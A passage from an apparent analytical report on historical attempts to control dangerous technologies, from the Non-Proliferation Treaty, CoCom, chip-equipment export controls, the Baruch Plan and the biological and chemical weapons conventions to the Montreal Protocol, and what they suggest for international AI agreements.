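| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
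| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India's first test |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Robert Einhorn, an American arms control specialist, gives the treaty most of the credit. He argues that Kennedy's forecast would have come true without it and the norm, inspections, export controls and threat of sanctions that grew up around it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, says that more countries have given up weapons programmes than have started them since the treaty took effect. South Africa dismantled its own bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

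Sceptics answer that the treaty mostly attracted countries that didn't want the bomb. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Most of the countries with active programmes also stayed out at first, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

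The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have worked alongside other pressures. South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies, had signed it but still worked secretly towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw support they depended on. The treaty gave the United States a rule to enforce and inspectors who could notice a breach, but it wasn't enough by itself. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, so they might have stayed non-nuclear even without the treaty.

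Kennedy's forecast is also a poor estimate of how many countries would have built a bomb without the treaty. He meant it as a warning, and he made it before some of the American guarantees and pressure that later discouraged countries from building one. Without the treaty there would probably have been several more nuclear states, but not as many as the gap between nine and twenty suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reports that most experts think the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

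The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, with about 190 members, who extended it indefinitely in 1995. But its bargain, in which five countries keep the weapons that everyone else gives up, has become harder to defend. Beyond Nuclear International's *Non-proliferation without disarmament doesn’t work* (2026) criticises this arrangement. Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?*, by the political scientist Joseph Nye, reports that some governments are having doubts about non-proliferation. One obvious reason is that Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

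### CoCom and the Toshiba case

In 1949, without seeking Soviet agreement, the United States and its main European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China too. Membership grew to 17 countries, including Japan and Australia. CoCom kept three lists of controlled items, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, such as advanced computers and machine tools.

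CoCom had no treaty, a tiny staff and no power to punish anyone. Members decided unanimously which goods to list and when to allow exceptions, and each government then applied the rules to its own companies. The arrangement held largely because the allies depended on the United States, which could cut off aid under a 1951 law to countries that sold listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Europeans traded more with the East and usually wanted shorter lists, though by the late 1970s the Americans were asking for the most exceptions.

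The best-known violation of CoCom's rules was by Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. In the early 1980s it sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the control systems. The exporters told the Japanese authorities the machines were simpler models that CoCom allowed. Nobody found out until an employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985.

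The case became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, the heads of the parent company resigned, and Congress later banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their controls. The military damage is less certain. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines much harder to track, but the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, a Soviet spy in the US Navy, had also told Moscow how easily its submarines could be followed.

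CoCom pushed much of the competition into espionage and copying. In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving France thousands of documents that described an organised effort to steal Western technology, including lists of what Soviet ministries wanted. The Soviet computer industry had also decided to copy IBM's machines, which gave it working designs but kept it several years behind. The controls were also expensive for the countries that applied them. A panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in one year.

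CoCom seems to have widened a gap in computing that the Soviet system had created. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged behind even without CoCom, because its factories were bad at turning inventions into reliable products and its managers had little reason to take risks with new equipment. But it could have bought many of the machines it had to steal or do without, and its armed forces would probably have benefited first.

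CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet bloc, its main target, had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, works by consensus and lets each member decide on its own exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Wassenaar as a precedent for controls on computing power. It was of little use for denying technology to China, because Russia could block additions to the control lists.

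### Controls on chip-making equipment

The United States instead worked with the few countries whose companies make the most advanced chip-making machines. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to sell China a machine using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the smallest features on a chip. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and a wide range of chip-making equipment to China. It needed allies because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought similar equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies.

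The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The arrangement has no committee or common control list, so the allies' rules have often lagged behind the American ones. In December 2024 the United States extended its own rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

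Chinese companies used the delays to stock up, and in 2024 more than a third of ASML's sales were in China. They also learned to make more advanced chips with the machines they had. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without EUV, by printing the finest layers in several passes. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but a government that wants independence may accept these drawbacks. Smugglers supplied some of the AI chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally.

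China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. The Soviet bloc bought little from CoCom's members, while China is one of the chip industry's biggest customers. China also processes most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad export controls on rare earths. Weeks later China and the United States suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year as part of their trade truce.

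American policy on finished chips has moved back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In December it decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The EUV ban has been much steadier, and by the start of 2026 ASML had never sold China an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

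Without these controls, Chinese factories would probably have had EUV machines since about 2020 and would be making many more advanced chips. China had already announced in 2015 that it wanted to make most of its own chips, so it would have tried to replace foreign equipment eventually. But the restrictions gave Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign machines, and gave the government a reason to spend far more. The controls have therefore gained the United States and its allies several years, but have also made China a more determined competitor. If the Chinese EUV programme succeeds by 2030, the ban on those machines will have delayed China by roughly a decade.

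## Which attempts to control a technology failed, and why?

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international ownership, but the talks had effectively failed within a year. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a huge scale for nearly two decades. Looking only at treaties that worked is misleading, because the failures might share the same features. The ban on chemical weapons is a useful comparison because it closely resembles the biological one but has worked much better.

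### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb, so other governments looked to it for a plan. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, led the committee responsible for the plan. The committee passed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied the central idea.

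In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues considered a simple ban enforced by inspectors and unanimously rejected it. Much of the work of making reactor fuel is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine onwards. One type of uranium plant alone might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a factory that used a new method. Above all, governments that ran dangerous plants would suspect one another, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

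The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do research and generate power under licence. International ownership would make inspection much easier, because any nationally owned uranium mine would break the rules, whatever the uranium was for. The scheme was possible only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no single country would get them all.

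The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs for a period the consultants did not specify. Acheson's committee accepted that even the early disclosures carried some risk, estimating that they might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year bomb programme.

### What Baruch changed

Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. According to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, a Senate chairman promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after he pledged to disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He took most of his advisers from banking, and the consultants declined to stay on under him.

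On 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed to the UN commission a plan that kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and barred countries from using their Security Council veto to protect violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, enforcement was Baruch's one major change, and the consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

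*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) identifies two more important changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he made a survey of uranium deposits one of the first steps. The survey formally applied to every country, but it would have put the Soviet Union at a greater disadvantage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

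| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a late stage, with no date | The US gives them up once controls and penalties work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Not mentioned | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, and the Security Council veto stays |

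### Disarmament first or inspection first

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted to ban atomic weapons by treaty first, and then have a committee work out how to check compliance.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army in Europe. If it destroyed its bombs first, a hidden Soviet programme could leave it defenceless. The Soviet Union would show the Americans where to aim their bombs if it opened its mines and laboratories first, and the Americans could then abandon the agreement. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a plan that let the stages overlap, but the UN's instructions to the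 commission called for each stage to succeed before the next began.

Technical doubts were not the main obstacle. In October 1946 the commission's scientific committee reported that it knew of no scientific reason why effective control would be impossible. The Soviet member, however, called its conclusions hypothetical because the Americans had supplied so little information.

Documents from Stalin's papers, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that the Soviet position shifted slightly, although the Department of Energy's history says that neither side showed any inclination to move. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitry Skobeltsyn, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.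 But the Soviet Union had a veto there, and a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside control at all.

The commission adopted its report, with Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto made Security Council approval impossible, and the council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

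### Was the plan a sincere offer?

Many Americans regarded the plan as a sincere and generous offer. The foreword to Wu's study calls it a serious attempt at international control, and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls it revolutionary. The only country with the bomb was publicly offering to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants, at least, believed their scheme could work.

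Zaidi and Dafoe are much less sure about Baruch and Truman. They report that historians now consider Baruch weakly committed to international control, if at all. The order of steps in his plan created what they call a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets early and leave before giving up much itself. They think the administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and carried on for propaganda. They also cite one historian who thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

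Baruch's offer was probably sincere only in a narrow sense. He would have welcomed Soviet acceptance of the whole plan, but he preferred no agreement to a serious concession because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. A more generous American offer would probably have failed too, because Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

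### Could better diplomacy have saved it?

Some American mistakes were avoidable. Baruch made the veto his central issue, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to retreat.

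American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and because it was secret, few people could challenge his estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

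Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union were already quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran, the discovery of Soviet spies had alarmed the American public, and Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his rule. The result might have changed only if circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in military strength.

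This judgement is persuasive but uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the Baruch Plan is a single case, in which one big shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They therefore put more weight on how officials reached their decisions than on the plan's failure.

### A ban without inspectors

A quarter of a century later, governments agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections, the subject that had divided them in 1946. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union had always disliked inspections, and the United States could accept a treaty without them because germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

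The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but they may keep them for vaccines and other peaceful or protective work. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused might have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. The programme's staff prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons.

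In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the city. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, gave Britain a detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. A team of American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

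Alibek also said that, until he toured American sites in December 1991, he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme. Inspections might therefore have made Soviet cheating harder and removed one of the excuses for it.

In 1995 members began negotiating a verification protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories and allowed visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would expose defence research and company secrets without catching a determined cheater. The rejection effectively ended the talks. The point about cheaters is strong, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a tiny sample and later destroy the evidence. But visits can make cheating riskier without catching every cheater. The American government also had secret defensive projects to hide, which *The New York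 Times* revealed that September. One of them had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

### The chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both under supervision. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also visit ordinary chemical plants. The consultants of 1946 would probably have expected this system to fail, since it leaves the plants with their owners and relies on inspection.

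| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Declarations | Voluntary yearly reports since 1987 | Compulsory |
| Inspectors | None | Yes |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of about four | About 500 |
| Checked destruction of stocks | None | All declared stocks |
| Main known violations | Soviet programme until about 1992 | Syrian attacks, nerve agent poisonings linked to Russia |

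Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all of it had been destroyed, though Russia and the United States finished years after the final deadline of 2012.

The figure of 100% covers only the stockpiles that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in several attacks, including one on Douma in 2018.

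In 2017 Russia declared that it had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. The next year somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and in 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar substance. Britain and other governments blamed Russia, which denied it. The United States has since accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

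A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no government has ever done so. The organisation has been good at confirming the destruction of weapons that governments want to give up, but much less successful at finding hidden weapons or punishing the governments that hide them.

### What explains the difference?

The lack of inspection is the obvious explanation for failure. The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme just as it signed a treaty that nobody could check, which suggests that the lack of inspectors made cheating easier. But a demand for inspectors in 1972 might have kept the Soviet Union out, as American demands for inspection did in 1946. Governments may also accept inspectors mainly for weapons they have already decided to abandon. In that case, the decision to abandon the weapons would explain both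 the inspections and the treaties' success.

Chemical weapons provide some evidence that countries give up weapons they have little use for. By the 1980s the great powers had little need for chemical weapons, because masks and protective suits reduced their effect and nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. The treaty still mattered because it required Russia to destroy its weapons too. The military usefulness of biological weapons is harder to judge. The American government decided in 1969 that it could do without them, but Soviet leaders, who also had plenty of nuclear weapons, evidently disagreed.

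Industry support probably also helped the chemical treaty. American chemical companies took part in trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because they would have lost trade if the United States had stayed out. American drug companies resisted routine visits under the biological protocol because they feared exposing their secrets. But the technology may explain this difference, because a chemical plant is easier to check without learning its secrets than a laboratory whose most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria.

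Negotiators had been discussing chemical weapons since the late 1960s, but they made most of their progress after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987. The end of the Cold War clearly helped, but it wasn't enough by itself, since the talks on the biological protocol took place entirely after the Cold War and still failed. It also wasn't necessary for agreeing on inspections, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced in the middle of the Cold War.

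The biological and chemical treaties differ in inspection, industry support, timing and, at least in the Soviet case, military usefulness. Any of these factors could explain the results, alone or in combination. If each is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, and these treaties cover only two. A historian would need two treaties that differed only in inspection to isolate its effect, and no such pair exists.

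Adding more treaties to the comparison helps only a little, because each brings new differences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The details of each case are more informative than whether the treaty succeeded or failed. In the Soviet germ programme's case, they are reasonable evidence that inspectors would have made the programme harder to hide, but they don't show that the Soviet Union would ever have let inspectors in.

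## Do the lessons of these cases hold for AI?

Researchers who compare many agreements tend to give similar advice: agree on something narrow, limit things that outsiders can count, let each side keep what it values most, and build institutions before a crisis. AI diplomacy since 2023 fits much of this advice. But this is a weak test of the advice, because governments haven't yet agreed to limit anything that the United States or China badly wants.

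### What makes arms control succeed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even without a signed agreement.

In their explanation, states must want the limit, and the limit must be workable. Whether states want it depends on how useful the weapon is in battle and how horrible it seems. A workable limit needs a clear rule that armies can obey in practice, a way to see what the other side is doing, and preferably only a few countries that need to agree. Usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but gas is the one that most states have given up.

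In 1139 Pope Innocent II renewed a ban on using crossbows against Christians, but the crossbow let a barely trained soldier kill an armoured knight, and within decades European armies used it widely. Between the world wars, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships instead of banning submarines. A submarine that surfaced to warn a ship's crew became an easy target, so navies abandoned the rules in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually hold better than rules about use. The American–Soviet missile treaties worked despite their complicated rules, probably because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

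An agreement's legal status seems to have made almost no difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars. They also kept to some informal understandings, mainly because they feared an enemy would respond in kind. If this is right, being voluntary doesn't by itself make the AI declarations weak.

"No AI" is not a rule that every soldier could understand, as "no gas" was. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a promise by nineteenth-century governments to fight without industrial technology. They think limits on particular military uses are more realistic, and suggest defining some of them by visible features. For instance, governments could ban all small armed drones, because it is hard to check whether a drone has clever software. Scharre and Lamberth wrote about military AI, so applying their findings to the training of general-purpose models is extrapolation.

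### What treaties measurably achieve

The statistical evidence is bleaker. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and their colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. They looked for every quantitative study of treaties among more than two countries. Poirier told Nautilus, a science magazine, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

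Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. The study found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments wanted diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences afterwards. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no visible difference.

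The AI agreements look poor by this standard because none includes penalties. The Council of Europe convention relies on complaints, oversight and reports, the features that showed no benefit.

The review also suggests that treaties achieve less as the negotiating group grows. The AI summits generally fit this pattern, since the text with the most signatories is the weakest. But in Seoul, a larger group of ministers signed a far more specific text than the leaders did.

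These findings can't settle whether the same is true for AI. A treaty may have no measurable effect because nobody collected good data, and countries that join treaties differ from those that stay out in ways that are hard to correct for. The sample also leaves out agreements between two countries, such as SALT and the ABM Treaty, and so would leave out a deal between Washington and Beijing.

Researchers found larger treaty effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification or later. Poirier and Hoffman therefore suspect that negotiating and signing change behaviour by themselves, which is encouraging for soft law. Bletchley may be an example, since Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the summit and a network of institutes met a year later.

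### The Montreal Protocol

An average can hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. It began the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later revisions required a complete phase-out by 1996. The protocol now has 198 parties.

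DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market in CFCs, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Jehn (2026) writes that major producers backed a phase-out only after finding substitutes, and that DuPont then pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions.

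Other producing countries, including Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, resisted regulation. According to an account published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so under such a limit they could have protected their own supply by cutting exports, leaving their customers short. The final text instead limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

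Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. The OECD describes the trade restrictions as novel and lists the procedure for tightening the limits among the treaty's important innovations. That procedure let members speed up the phase-out for everybody without ratifying a new treaty.

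*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries. The consensus was less complete than this suggests. Governments signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers confirmed what caused the hole only after governments had signed the protocol. Disagreement about AI's risks therefore needn't rule out a treaty.

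The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem for the comparison. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but nobody has a safer replacement that would give a country everything it wants from frontier AI. The industry's structure is more similar, because a few companies dominate the most advanced chips and models. A developer that was ahead on safety might gain from strict rules, as DuPont did, though critics would probably call this "regulatory capture", the charge David Sacks made against Anthropic.

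Trade measures may transfer better. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and a country that joined could trade again, so outsiders had a reason to accept the limits. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international body that would certify whether countries met AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but China can't end those restrictions by joining a treaty.

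### What three crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could make a binding AI agreement possible. They studied three earlier crises through published sources and interviews with experts.

| Crisis | Scale | What helped or hindered | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in assets lost | All major economies suffered at once, and central banks already had the powers to act | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks |
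| WannaCry, a cyberattack that locked computers for ransom, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Experts shared information informally, but no international body was responsible | Little, beyond clearer norms against attacking services such as hospitals |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | Governments blamed one another, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything | A pandemic agreement whose key commitments are missing or non-binding |

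The size of the disaster clearly didn't decide the result. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. WannaCry led to more change in Britain than internationally. It cost the health service £92 million, and the government then centralised its response to cyberattacks.

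Chesterman goes further and argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. Without the Second World War, for example, there would have been no United Nations.

The crisis thesis is plausible but hard to test. Wilkinson and colleagues examined only crises in detail, so they can't show how much rarer agreements are without a crisis. Tight budgets contributed more to the 1922 naval treaty than any sudden shock did, and governments had started work on the ozone layer before anyone reported the hole. Supporters of the thesis can also dismiss a disaster that produces no agreement as the wrong kind of disaster.

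### Four lessons and the AI record

The usual advice becomes testable if each piece predicts which AI efforts should have succeeded.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreements get further than broad ones | The US–China statement on nuclear weapons | The Seoul risk thresholds and the autonomous weapons talks |
| Limits hold better when outsiders can count what they cover | Companies loosened their own vague thresholds | No international test yet |
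| Rivals sign when each keeps what it values most | The New Delhi declaration and the SI Dialogue | The American refusal in Paris |
| Governments respond better to a shock if institutions already exist | Existing trade talks hosted the first new US–China exchange on AI | The network of safety institutes had no known part in it |

The statement on nuclear weapons was narrow, but it also required very little of the two presidents. The risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul were narrow too, but they might have forced a country to restrain its own companies, and governments dropped them. Narrowness probably helps mainly because narrow promises tend to demand less, so a narrow promise that demands a lot may be harder to obtain than a broad one that demands little.

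No government has accepted a numerical limit on AI in an international agreement. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early. Google DeepMind's switch from a numerical threshold to a vague one is some indirect evidence that numbers matter, because the vague threshold presumably left the company more freedom.

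Governments would also have to argue over what to count, as they did with CFCs. A freeze on computing power would preserve the large American lead over China, while an equal cap would remove most of it. Whatever they chose, the competition would probably shift to something else, as it shifted from missile launchers to warheads after 1972. With AI, it would most likely shift to better algorithms.

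Letting each side keep what it values most seems to attract signatures, since the New Delhi declaration required nobody to give anything up. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which asked it to give up almost nothing, so an objection to the UN or to a few phrases can be enough to prevent a signature. The claim is also nearly circular, because researchers often infer what a government valued most from what it refused to give up. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could freeze launchers and still keep the weapons they cared about more. But if the United States and China both value a lead in frontier AI most, it is hard to see how a serious limit could avoid restricting their pursuit of it.

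An institution's membership may matter more than the subject it was set up to handle. China doesn't belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so the network could hardly have hosted talks between China and the United States. The trade consultations were not designed for AI, but both governments were already using them.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

All these lessons rest on a small number of agreements. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has since collapsed. Researchers also tend to study the agreements that people remember. Talks that broke down in their first month, or never began, leave much less evidence.

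Scharre and Lamberth reduce this problem by including failures and some little-known successes. In seventeenth-century Japan, for example, the government took control of gun production, paid gunsmiths whether or not they worked, and ordered very few guns. Firearms almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for about 250 years. But Scharre and Lamberth judged each weapon's usefulness already knowing what had happened to it, and a weapon that armies refused to give up will look useful in hindsight.

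Another objection is that private companies build AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. Chesterman sees a "catastrophic mismatch" between the power to govern AI and the interest in doing so. The objection weakens the lessons from missiles, which companies made only for governments, more than the lessons from CFCs and industrial chemicals. Private companies made those too, and both treaties applied to these companies through national laws.

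The speed of AI development is a harder objection to answer. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty, but their first two major revisions came three and five years after the signing. A frontier model can be out of date within months. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that AI needs coordination "beyond what successful arms control achieved". That conclusion depends partly on the paper's own assessment of how intense the competition is, but the speed of development alone makes it plausible.

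### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Most of the precedents come from nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, call the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. Critics answer that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can detect radioactive material, but chips give off no radiation, and a country could change a system's software as soon as the inspectors left. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destructive power of atomic bombs was clear after Hiroshima.

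In a review of works that use the nuclear analogy, Hatz accepts most of these differences but replies that many uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can adapt the nuclear literature's terms for rivalry, such as "deterrence". Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals would deter each other from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.

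The analogy can also supply warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they reach very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind however good the security was. In 1946, serious officials considered plans for international ownership that were far more radical than the ideas governments discuss today. Hatz thinks it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

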